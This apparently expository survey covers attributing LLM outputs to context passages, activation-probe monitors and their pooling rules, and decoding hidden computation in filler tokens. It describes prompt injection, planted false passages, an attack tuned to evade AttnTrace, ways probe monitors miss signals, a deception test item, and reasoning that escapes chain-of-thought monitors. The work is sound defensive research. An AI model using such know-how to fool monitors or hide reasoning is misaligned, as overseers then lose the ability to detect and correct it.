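On the HotpotQA questions with five false passages, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. Precision equals recall here because each method returned five passages and five were planted. All rows use Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Model runs for 50 passages | Planted passages found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 50 | 27% | 27.1 |
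| Each passage alone | 50 | 77% | 2.1 |
| Shapley values from 10 random orders | 500 | 75% | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 500 | 74% | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | up to about 840 | 80% | 135.3 |
| Average attention | 1 | 75% | 0.8 |
| AT2 (learned weights for heads) | 1, after training | 66% | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 30 | 95% | 8.1 |

The gain in accuracy is mostly limited to false passages. When instructions were injected into long documents, AttnTrace and TracLLM did about equally well. On one set of long stories, both had a precision of 0.96, but AttnTrace took 44 seconds and TracLLM took 645.

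AttnTrace also handles joint evidence. It found 99% of the passages in the entertainment-magazine test. In a harder test, the attacker split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the text. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. RAGOrigin, which scores each passage separately, found only 28% to 37%, although it did better than AttnTrace on the ordinary false passages (97% on HotpotQA).

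With 40% of the text in each subset, all four pieces of evidence appear together in fewer than one of the 30 subsets on average. Such trials would be of little use to a removal method. AttnTrace supplies the finished output each time, so the model can attend to one piece even when the others are missing. For the same reason, its scores can't show whether the output needed all the pieces.

All these tests use planted attacks, which stand out more than ordinary evidence does. When the output came from a closed model such as GPT-5, the researchers measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B instead, so the scores describe how Llama processes the text. Removing the five highest-scoring passages still cut the success rate of an injected instruction on GPT-5 from 60% to zero, which shows that the scores located the attack. But this is weak evidence that Llama's attention would explain an ordinary GPT-5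 answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried to evade AttnTrace by optimizing a planted text to produce the wrong answer while drawing little of the model's attention. The attack succeeded on at least 94% of 50 questions, but AttnTrace identified the planted text every time. It was hard to reduce the attention on the text without losing the attack's effect.

Tracing can also help programs that detect injected instructions, which often fail on long texts. AttnTrace tested two detectors on the full context, then on only the three passages its method ranked highest. DataSentinel flagged every full context as an attack, including the clean ones, so it missed no attacks. After tracing, it flagged at most 6% of clean contexts but missed 10% to 21% of attacks across five types. Both of AttentionTracker's error rates fell, with false alarms dropping from 13% to 6% or less and misses on the simplest attack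 from 64% to 21%.

### RISE and the problem of exact duplicates

The methods so far try to give every copy a high score. RISE takes the opposite view and credits a passage only with what it adds to the rest. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, define the contribution of passage $C_i$ to the output $T$ as

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i}), \qquad \mathrm{RISE}_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}.$$

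Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the output, on average over many prompts, when all the other passages are already known. The number of model runs depends on the estimation method. A version that uses stored representations of the passages needs no additional runs per passage.

Exact duplicates both score zero, according to a corollary in the paper. That is right if we want to know whether we can delete one passage and lose nothing. It also stops an attacker from making an instruction look important by repeating it. But it's a serious defect if we want to know where the answer came from, because the true source's score drops to zero as soon as someone repeats it. Anyone who prunes a context by deleting every passage that scores zero will delete both copies and lose the answer.

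The corollary also conflicts with other parts of the paper. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with three people giving directions to a café, where the second repeats what the first said. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but their corollary gives both none. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves all the original scores unchanged, but under the corollary, adding an exact copy of a passage reduces the original's score to zero.

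The experiments don't distinguish RISE from leave-one-out. On 30 GPT-2 prompts with overlapping passages, the two methods had identical results on both measures. On 20 question-answering examples with repeated text, RISE scored 0.50, removal 0.73 and plain attention 0.29 on a measure of how far each method split credit among duplicates, where lower is better.

The most useful part of the paper for repeated evidence is its score for a group $g$ of passages, $I(C_g; T \mid C_{\setminus g})$. Two copies that each get zero when scored separately get full credit as a group. The group score can also be split into steps, where the first copy gets all the credit and the second gets none because it adds nothing to the first. This gives the answer Sengupta and colleagues wanted for the café, but someone has to choose which copy comes first.

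### Scoring interactions and groups

To find out whether either passage is enough or both are needed, we have to score combinations. One way is to write the output as a sum with one term for every set of passages:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

The terms $m(T)$ are called Möbius coefficients. With only two passages, the pair's coefficient is the pairwise interaction. In the parcel example, the coefficient is 1 for the direct statement, 1 for the pair of indirect statements, and −1 for all three together, so the coefficients show both routes to the answer.

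Computing every coefficient takes $2^d$ model runs for $d$ passages, and even 50 passages have 1,225 pairs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Kang, Erginbas and others that has guarantees for recovering the coefficients if only a few are nonzero and they lie in random places. Joint evidence can meet the first condition because a single chain of facts needs one coefficient, but repeated evidence doesn't, because ten copies need 1,023. It therefore makes sense to merge passages with the same content before looking for interactions.

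It takes less compute to pick five candidates with AttnTrace or TracLLM, then run the model on all 32 combinations of them with the other passages removed. The results give every interaction among the five exactly. One more run, with the five removed and all the other passages restored, tests whether the shortlist is complete. If the output is still likely, either the other passages contain more copies of the evidence or the model can produce the answer without them, and a run with no passages can distinguish the two cases. This approach fails when the evidence is spread over too many passages to shortlist, because even ten candidates require 1,024 runs.

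### Faster leave-one-out scores by sketching

Leave-one-out is slow for long contexts. The sketching method of Liaw and colleagues, from November 2026, estimates all the scores together. Each passage gets a number $w_i$ between 0 (present) and 1 (fully masked), which reduces the attention it can receive. Near the full prompt, the output is

$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i b_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, w_i w_j + \dots$$

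Removing only passage $i$ changes the output by $b_i + T_{ii}$ plus higher-order terms. One backward pass gives every $b_i$ exactly. To estimate the $T_{ii}$, the method measures how the gradient changes along a random direction $g$. In simplified form, if the entries of $g$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then $g_i \sum_j T_{ij} g_j$ averages to $T_{ii}$, so each run estimates $T_{ii}$ for every passage. The method estimates higher-order terms in a similar way and computes the few most uncertain scores directly.

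For an error of about $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs, however long the context is. The guarantee assumes that the higher terms shrink quickly, which the paper calls stability. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internals.

The test used Llama-3.2-1B and a single prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. The terms shrank as the assumption requires, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier type of sketch. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing the 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

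A faster leave-one-out score still misses repeated evidence. If two passages both state the answer, then $\phi(w) = 1 - w_1 w_2$, because the output fails only when both are masked. The terms $b_1$, $b_2$, $T_{11}$ and $T_{22}$ are all zero, so both passages correctly get a leave-one-out score of zero. The redundancy appears in $T_{12}$ and $T_{21}$, both −½, but the method averages these terms away as noise.

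### Which method suits which question

| Question | Method | Model runs | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output change without this one passage? | Leave-one-out, or sketching for very long contexts | One per passage, or a number that doesn't grow with length | Copies score zero |
| Could this passage produce the output alone? | Each passage alone | One per passage | Parts of joint evidence score near zero |
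| What would many different removals do, in text that rarely repeats itself? | ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Many copies of one fact |
| Which passages carried a planted or repeated message? | AttnTrace | 30 | Attention in a stand-in model may not match the original |
| The same question, without access to attention weights | TracLLM | Often over 1,000 | More relevant passages than $K$ |
| Is either passage enough, or are both needed? | All combinations of a shortlist | 32 for five passages | Evidence outside the shortlist |
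| How much does a set of copies contribute as a whole? | Removing the set together | One per set | Copies that nobody recognised as copies |

TracLLM also works with models that return only text. For these models, it compares the wording of each new output with the original output instead of using probabilities.

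## Which token positions an activation monitor should read

The attribution methods covered so far explain an output that already exists, but a monitor has to classify a text while the model is processing it. The tool that needs the least compute for this is an activation probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its probes need about a millionth of the compute of monitors built from mid-sized language models. Because a probe can produce one score per token, the monitor needs a pooling rule to combine the scores into a single verdict, and that rule determines which positions count.

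### From one score per token to one verdict

A linear probe scores the activation $a_s$ at token $s$ as $z_s = \theta\cdot a_s$, where $\theta$ is a learned direction. McKenzie and colleagues compare six ways to compute a single score for a text of $S$ tokens. A sigmoid then turns that score into a number between 0 and 1.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $z_S$ |
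| Mean | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s z_s$ |
| Max | $\max_s z_s$ |
| Max of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} z_{i+t}$ |
| Softmax | $\sum_s w_s z_s$, with $w_s = e^{z_s/\phi} / \sum_r e^{z_r/\phi}$ |
| Attention | $\sum_s w_s\,(\theta_v\cdot a_s)$, with $w_s = e^{\theta_q\cdot a_s} / \sum_r e^{\theta_q\cdot a_r}$ |

The rolling rule averages over windows of $T$ tokens and keeps the highest average. Softmax pooling approaches the mean when the temperature $\phi$ is very large and the max when it is very small. Attention pooling learns one direction, $\theta_v$, to score each token and another, $\theta_q$, to weight that score.

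Suppose a monitor scores every token in three 100-token texts. The first text is harmful, and the evidence is concentrated at a full stop in the middle, which scores 6 while every other token scores −0.5. The second is also harmful, but the signal is weak and even, with every token scoring 0.5. The third is harmless, but one word, such as "emergency", scores 2, and the rest score −0.5.

| Pooling rule | Strong signal at one full stop | Weak signal throughout | Harmless |
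|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mean | −0.44 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| Max | 6.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 1$ | 5.16 | 0.50 | −0.23 |

The mean almost entirely dilutes the signal at the full stop. It puts the first text only 0.04 above the harmless one, a gap too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between texts, while the max keeps the full 6. The mean works better for the weak signal. It puts the second text almost a point above the harmless one, while the max puts it 1.5 points below, so any max threshold that catches the second text also flags the harmless one.

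The last two rules classify all three texts correctly with a threshold of zero, but only because their settings suit these scores. With the settings McKenzie and colleagues used ($\phi = 5$ and a window of 40 tokens), the first text would score −0.27 and −0.34, respectively.

A monitor that runs during generation has to update its overall score after every token. If a conversation has 1,000 harmless tokens that each score −0.5, followed by 100 harmful ones that each score 1, the running mean is still −0.36. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar effect with attention pooling, where a request for instructions on harassing people could score lower if it came after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. A running max has the opposite problem. It never falls, so one stray high score flags the conversation permanently, and longer texts have more chances of a stray score. If the scores were independent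 draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected max would be about 1.5 for 10 tokens and 3.2 for 1,000.

### What a high score at a token means

A high score at a token shows where information can be read, but not which words supplied it, because the activation includes information from earlier tokens.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows this in an experiment with identical answers, using deception probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test item, an AI salesperson assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt isn't made of cotton. The system prompt makes this true in one version and false in the other, but the answer is identical in both, and the probes read only the answer. Over 54 examples, four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. AUROC is the probability that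 a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Heat maps of the two answers would differ even though the words are the same, and the difference can only have come from the system prompt.

The probes may not have detected the lie at all. The deceptive version of the T-shirt prompt also promises the assistant a high reward for a sale, so a probe could succeed by detecting the incentive. The training examples have a similar weakness, since they differ only in whether the system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive. Restricting the probe to the answer stops it from reading the word "deceptive" directly, but attention can carry that word's content into the answer. On a test set where the system prompt stayed the same and only the answers differed, the best probe scored only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to the test set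 being less similar to the training data, which could explain the low score whether the probes detected lies or cues in the prompt.

In a heat map of probe scores, a highlighted full stop may reflect the whole sentence before it, because models store a lot of information about earlier text at punctuation. Reviewers will tend to read the highlighted words as the offending ones, and they can just as easily overlook the most important words because their scores are low. In the T-shirt example, the key sentence says that the shirt is made of cotton. The model processes that sentence before anyone has lied about it, so there is no reason to expect a deception probe to respond there.

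The map should also match the pooling rule. With mean pooling, every token's score counts equally toward the output. With max pooling, only the highest-scoring token determines the output, so the colours of the other tokens are irrelevant. With attention pooling, a token contributes its weight times its score, and either number alone can mislead. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight was on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

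To find which words caused a flag, we have to change the text and run the model again. McKenzie and colleagues did this with a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", which their probe had flagged. Without "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the message, which is better evidence that the word mattered than any highlighting on it. Gradients and relevance propagation can help choose which words to test, since both can start from a probe's score as well as from a logit. For reviewers, we could caption the highlight as the point by which the monitor had detected the problem, and use a separate test to find the cause.

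### Excluding BOS and rescaling other large activations

The activation at BOS is the same for every prompt and can be thousands of times larger than the activations at other tokens, so a probe gives it a constant score that may be huge. Suppose that score is 50, while all other tokens score between −6 and 6. Max pooling then returns 50 for every text, and softmax pooling with $\phi = 1$ returns nearly the same score. Mean pooling adds about 50 divided by the length of the text, or 5 points for 10 tokens and 0.05 for 1,000, so short texts look more dangerous. If the BOS score is −50 instead, max pooling is unaffected, but mean pooling makes short texts look harmless. Last-token pooling is unaffected in both cases.

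Leaving BOS out of the pool does not hurt the monitor, as long as it is left out in both training and use. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline also has massive activations, but unlike BOS it can hold evidence from the text before it, so rescaling it is better than excluding it. However, dividing the whole activation vector by its length shrinks the small entries, where that evidence would be, to almost nothing. It is safer to standardize each entry separately across the training data, or to drop the few entries that are always huge. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports that averaging activations scaled to equal length did much worse than reading the last token, though the scaling may not be the only reason.

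Chat templates cause a milder distortion by diluting the pooled signal. Bajwa and Poesio removed template tokens from their high-stakes data for this reason, because they made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. Shorter messages are diluted more. If a template adds 60 tokens that score zero, a 20-token message keeps 25% of its mean score and a 200-token message keeps 77%. However, a marker after the message can hold information about it, so it's worth testing the monitor with and without those markers.

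### When the last token is enough

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical advice, where the model's answer could do serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with similar results, and the attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. The two max rules came close to the top three methods only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to identify high stakes.

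Bajwa and Poesio found the same order for high-stakes messages in a smaller model, but not for sycophancy, where the assistant agrees with a user's false claim. These are their AUROC results for logistic regression probes on unfamiliar data:

| Behaviour | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes interaction | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Deception | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| Sycophancy | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

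The best sycophancy probe, at 0.879, also read the last token. Its direction was the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The same kind of probe with mean pooling scored 0.802. The reversal occurs because whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole conversation, while the sycophantic and candid replies differ only near the end, as in "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and "I think 18 − 12 = 6". Mean pooling dilutes that difference with the words the replies share. Attention pooling can learn which tokens to weight most, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer token.

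So these results reflect how the researchers built the test sets as much as they reflect the behaviours. For detecting sycophancy in a long, rambling reply, the mean over token positions might well work better.

AUROC also overstates the performance of a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Bajwa and Poesio's mean probe caught only 5% of high-stakes conversations at that rate, despite its AUROC of 0.774. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

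### Why max pooling helps in some studies and hurts in others

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ways of reading probes for an answer's truth and a review's sentiment. Max pooling performed worse than reading the last token in all six cases.

| Concept | Model | AUROC at the last token | Change with max | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
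| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The comparison put max pooling at a greater disadvantage than mean pooling. For mean pooling, Sadeghi and Becker computed a new direction from averaged activations. For max pooling, they applied the direction fitted at the last token to every token, although mid-sentence activations have a different average and spread. They also tried max pooling with the direction from averaged activations, which never beat the last token, but they didn't fit a direction on all positions separately. As they say, the result shows that a last-token direction transfers badly to other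 tokens, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on every token would do worse.

In other studies, "max pooling" means taking the largest value of each *entry* across tokens and scoring the resulting vector. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the probe's direction is (1, 1). Both tokens score 0, so the highest token score is 0. The entry-by-entry max is (3, 3), which scores 6 even though neither token contains any signal.

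Max pooling keeps the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens, which makes sense only if each entry means something by itself. A feature that responds to insults, for instance, keeps its peak value however long the text is. In raw activations, one entry usually mixes many features. Tillman and Mossing compared raw activations from a version of GPT-4o with the features of a sparse autoencoder, on tasks that included detecting harassment, violence and false answers. Max pooling substantially improved the probes that used features but made the probes on raw activations worse. Even with features, reading the last token worked better than max pooling for the sentiment of film reviews, probably because the model had already gathered the sentiment there and the other tokens mostly added noise.

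Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, got a similar gain without a sparse autoencoder. Their detector looks for false statements in a model's answers. A small trained network converts each token's activation into 256 features, the detector takes the max of each feature over all tokens, and a linear layer scores the result. To test whether the order matters, they also pooled the raw activations before applying the network. With Llama-3.3-70B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, extracting features first raised the AUROC of max pooling from 0.880 to 0.937 but barely changed that of mean pooling (0.913 to 0.911). Across three models and four datasets, max pooling scored below mean pooling in 9 of 12 comparisons on raw activations and above it in all 12 on learned features.

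The mean stays flat because averaging activations and then multiplying by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying first and then averaging. Only the network's nonlinear step can make the order matter, and it made almost no difference here. In either order, averaging shrinks a feature present at one token in 100 to a hundredth of its value.

This dilution should get worse as answers get longer. Fujikawa and Sato also tested answers of up to 1,024 tokens. With Mistral-Nemo, max pooling scored 0.849, mean pooling 0.728 and a last-token probe 0.669. But only 69 of that model's training answers contained false statements, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

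The studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. They differ in where the evidence is, whether the probe was trained on the positions it later read, and whether the max is taken over scores, raw entries or learned features. Max pooling is a reasonable choice for local evidence when the probe has learned suitable features for every token, but a poor one when it is added to a last-token probe after training.

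When the location of the evidence is unknown, learned pooling is a safer default. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, classified toxic prompts from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The F1 score was 73.5% with fixed pooling, 80.5% with learned weights and 84.5% with a larger attention network, and the ranking was the same for two other models. Part of the gain may come from combining layers better, because the learned methods also learn how to weight the layers. The largest also has 35 million parameters, compared with about 3,000 for fixed pooling.

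### What sink scores reveal about false answers

BOS adds nothing useful to a pool of activations, but the *attention* on it can still tell a monitor something. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector for false answers, called SinkProbe, that looks only at attention weights. For each head, it computes essentially the measure $\alpha_k$ used earlier to find sinks. It sorts these averages, keeps the $k$ highest and discards the information about which tokens they belong to:

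$$z = \big[\,\alpha^{\ell h}_{(1)},\,\alpha^{\ell h}_{(2)},\,\dots,\,\alpha^{\ell h}_{(k)}\,\big]\quad\text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and head } h .$$

A logistic regression classifier then learns to separate false answers from correct ones.

Across four models and seven datasets, SinkProbe had the highest AUROC among attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 model-dataset pairs. Most of its leads were small, such as 0.890 against the runner-up's 0.881 on one dataset with Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the other detectors also measure sinks, but indirectly. One uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention weights, and Binkowski and colleagues show that each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself.

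The strongest sink in a head was almost always in the prompt, and was usually BOS. Lower-ranked sinks were increasingly likely to be in the generated answer. Results improved markedly as $k$ rose from 2 to 5, so the lower-ranked sinks add information that BOS doesn't provide.

Binkowski and colleagues argue that the classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, which can strongly affect what a head writes. Their evidence is indirect. For each layer, they measured how much longer the attention outputs were for false answers than for correct ones, and compared this difference with the weight the classifier gave to that layer. With Llama-3.2-3B, the difference and the weight both peaked in the middle layers on two datasets, but they diverged in some other layers. The way attention is distributed can also make an output long, so a long output doesn't prove that the sinks had long value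 vectors. Binkowski and colleagues call the finding correlational.

Attention sinks are not always empty. Even if a sink has a short value vector, a classifier can use changes in the amount of attention it draws. A sink with a long value vector may change the output directly. Deleting every token with high attention loses both signals. For a monitor, it makes sense to leave BOS out when pooling activations and to measure attention on BOS separately.

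The average attention on the first token falls as a text grows, so anyone who uses sink scores should check that they do better than a classifier given only the length of the answer. SinkProbe also discards the identity of the tokens, so its output doesn't indicate a position. A reviewer who wants to know which statement is false, or which part of the prompt led to it, needs another method.

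## How to read computation held at filler tokens

Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This only works if the steps that matter appear in the text. Suppose someone asks a model for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and it writes ten dots and then "128". It had to recall 35 and add 93, but the text shows neither step. The same ten dots could come before any other answer, so a monitor learns nothing by reading them. Researchers call such dots, or a run of counting numbers, filler tokens.

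Early tests suggested that models gained nothing from filler tokens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning with strings of dots on eight multiple-choice tasks and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024) then trained a 34-million-parameter model to detect whether any three entries in a list sum to zero modulo 10. With 12 entries, it was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% without. But it learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions whose steps could run in parallel. Later models benefit without such training. Greenblatt (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, 2025) raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% by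 appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to each problem. The same filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts from 18% to 34%, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026).

### Gains in two open-weight models

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states anyone with enough hardware can inspect. Each prompt had five worked examples, a question, filler tokens and the word "Answer:".

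| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% (easier problems) |

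Filler placed before the question didn't help. We'd expect this if the model works on the question at the filler positions, because the causal mask stops filler from attending to a question that comes after it. The model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, rose from 28.7% to 39.2% on the equations when it wrote 25 dots. The benefit depends heavily on the task, though. Greenblatt found no significant gain for DeepSeek V3 on nested arithmetic (16.7% to 18.0%).

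Filler tokens can raise a model's accuracy without holding any computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplications without worked examples, and adding counting tokens as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler had no access to the question in that test, so the gain had another cause, perhaps a change in positions or in how attention spreads. An auditor has to look inside the model to tell whether the filler holds computation.

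### The relay from question to filler to answer

In DeepSeek V3, filler changes where the answer position (the last token before the answer) gets its information. With or without filler, this position puts 70% to 90% of its attention on the instructions and worked examples. At layer 40, it puts another 15.8% on the question if there is no filler. With filler, the question's share falls to 3% or 4%, and the filler gets 13% with ten dots or 18% with a hundred. The filler positions attend to the question and to earlier filler. Brauer and colleagues call this a relay from question to filler to answer.

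This relay is easy to miss in a heat map. The hundred dots together get 18% of the attention, about five times as much as the question, but each dot averages only 0.18%, so none stands out.

Attention alone can't show that the dots hold anything useful, so the researchers also swapped the dots' contents between prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. The researchers run both prompts, then copy the keys and values at the filler positions in every layer from the silicon run into the Mozart run. Everything else stays the same, including the question about Mozart. If the dots hold nothing useful, this copying should not make 107 more likely.

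Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other prompt's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among all possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The test is demanding because the model can still attend directly to the original question.

On the equations, the swap raised the other prompt's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases but produced the other prompt's answer in only 6%, so it usually disrupted the calculation rather than replacing it. Disruption alone is weak evidence, since any foreign activation might cause it. The rise of the other prompt's specific answer is much harder to explain unless the filler held a value from that problem.

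Filler positions therefore differ from attention sinks, for which such a swap should change almost nothing.

### Intermediate values at particular positions

To see what the filler holds, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens. The lens applies the model's last step, which produces the next-token probabilities, to the state $h_{\ell i}$ at any layer $\ell$ and position $i$:

$$p_{\ell i} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell i})\big).$$

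Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into one logit per vocabulary token, and norm is the model's last normalization step. If "35" gets a high probability at a dot, the state there points toward the output "35", even though the model doesn't write it. The lens needs no training, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that intermediate states may be organised differently from the vectors the output layer normally receives. Like a probe, the lens may decode information the model doesn't use, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) combines it with interventions.

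When DeepSeek V3 did two-fact addition with ten dots, the lens showed the two numbers at different positions. Among questions the model answered correctly, the first number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", where it was the top number in 78.7% of cases. The second was easiest to read at a later dot (57.8%), and the sum at the answer position (88.5%). An auditor who reads only the dots would miss the best place to find the first number.

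A second swap tested whether these locations matter. The researchers used prompts with 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions including the label, and paired questions that differed only in the first number. Swapping all 53 positions raised the other prompt's answer by 70 ranks. Swapping only the 12 positions where the first number was readable with the lens raised it by 65 ranks, while swapping the other 41 raised it by 12. Results were similar for the second number. The answer therefore depends mainly on the positions identified with the lens.

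Other filler may spread its information more widely. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to count the variables in a piece of code, patching or probing activations at a single filler position revealed nothing useful. A probe that averaged over the whole filler span predicted the answer 70% of the time at layer 75, compared with 56% without filler.

### The decoding pipeline

The experiments above require knowing which number to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a pipeline for an auditor who doesn't know.

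1. **Collect the states.** Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. **Project each state onto the vocabulary.** Apply the logit lens in layers 30 to 60, because it is less reliable in earlier layers.
3. **Subtract the average over examples.** For each layer and position, subtract a token's average probability across $N$ examples from its probability in example $e$:

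$$r_e(t,\ell,i) = p_e(t \mid \ell,i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e'=1}^{N} p_{e'}(t \mid \ell,i).$$

4. **Add up the results over positions.** Keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position, sum each token's scores over all of them, and save the top 50 tokens.
5. **Interpret the list.** Give the 50 tokens and their scores to another language model, called the judge, without the original question or answer. The judge returns its best guess and up to ten alternatives.

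The subtraction removes tokens that score high whatever the question is. Suppose "filler" has a probability of 0.40 at some dot in every example, while "35" has 0.20 in the Mozart example and 0.01 on average. In the Mozart example, "filler" ranks first by raw probability, but after the subtraction it scores 0 and "35" scores 0.19.

The subtraction can also remove useful information. When the filler consisted of counting numbers, digits were common in every example, and removing them cut the rate at which one judge found both numbers within its top ten guesses from 90.6% to 79.1%. It makes sense to run the pipeline both with and without the subtraction.

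In one list from the paper, the top four tokens are, in order, the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and the sixth is "5". A reader who knows some chemistry can work out that the model was adding the atomic numbers of boron (5) and neptunium (93).

### How much the pipeline recovers

The table shows how often the intermediate value was among the top two tokens of the relevant kind (numbers or words), or among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

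| Task and model | Top two tokens, no judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

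Recovery was 82% to 94% with the better judge and 35% to 85% without a judge. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, but this probably doesn't inflate them much, because with ten dots, Sonnet recovered both numbers in 82.4% of DeepSeek V3's correct two-fact additions and 83.6% of its wrong ones.

The wrong answers also show where the calculation failed. In two-fact addition, the sum was among the top two numbers in 21.7% of correct cases but 2.0% of wrong ones. In the wrong cases, the model had usually recalled both atomic numbers but failed to add them. With capital cities, the city's name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so some of those errors were probably failures of recall.

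A judge could score well by guessing what such tasks usually involve, so the researchers ran three controls. When they gave the judge the token list from a different question, its success rate fell to around 1%, which rules out general guessing. The other two controls used two-fact addition with Sonnet:

| Token list given to the judge | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
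| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Both correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

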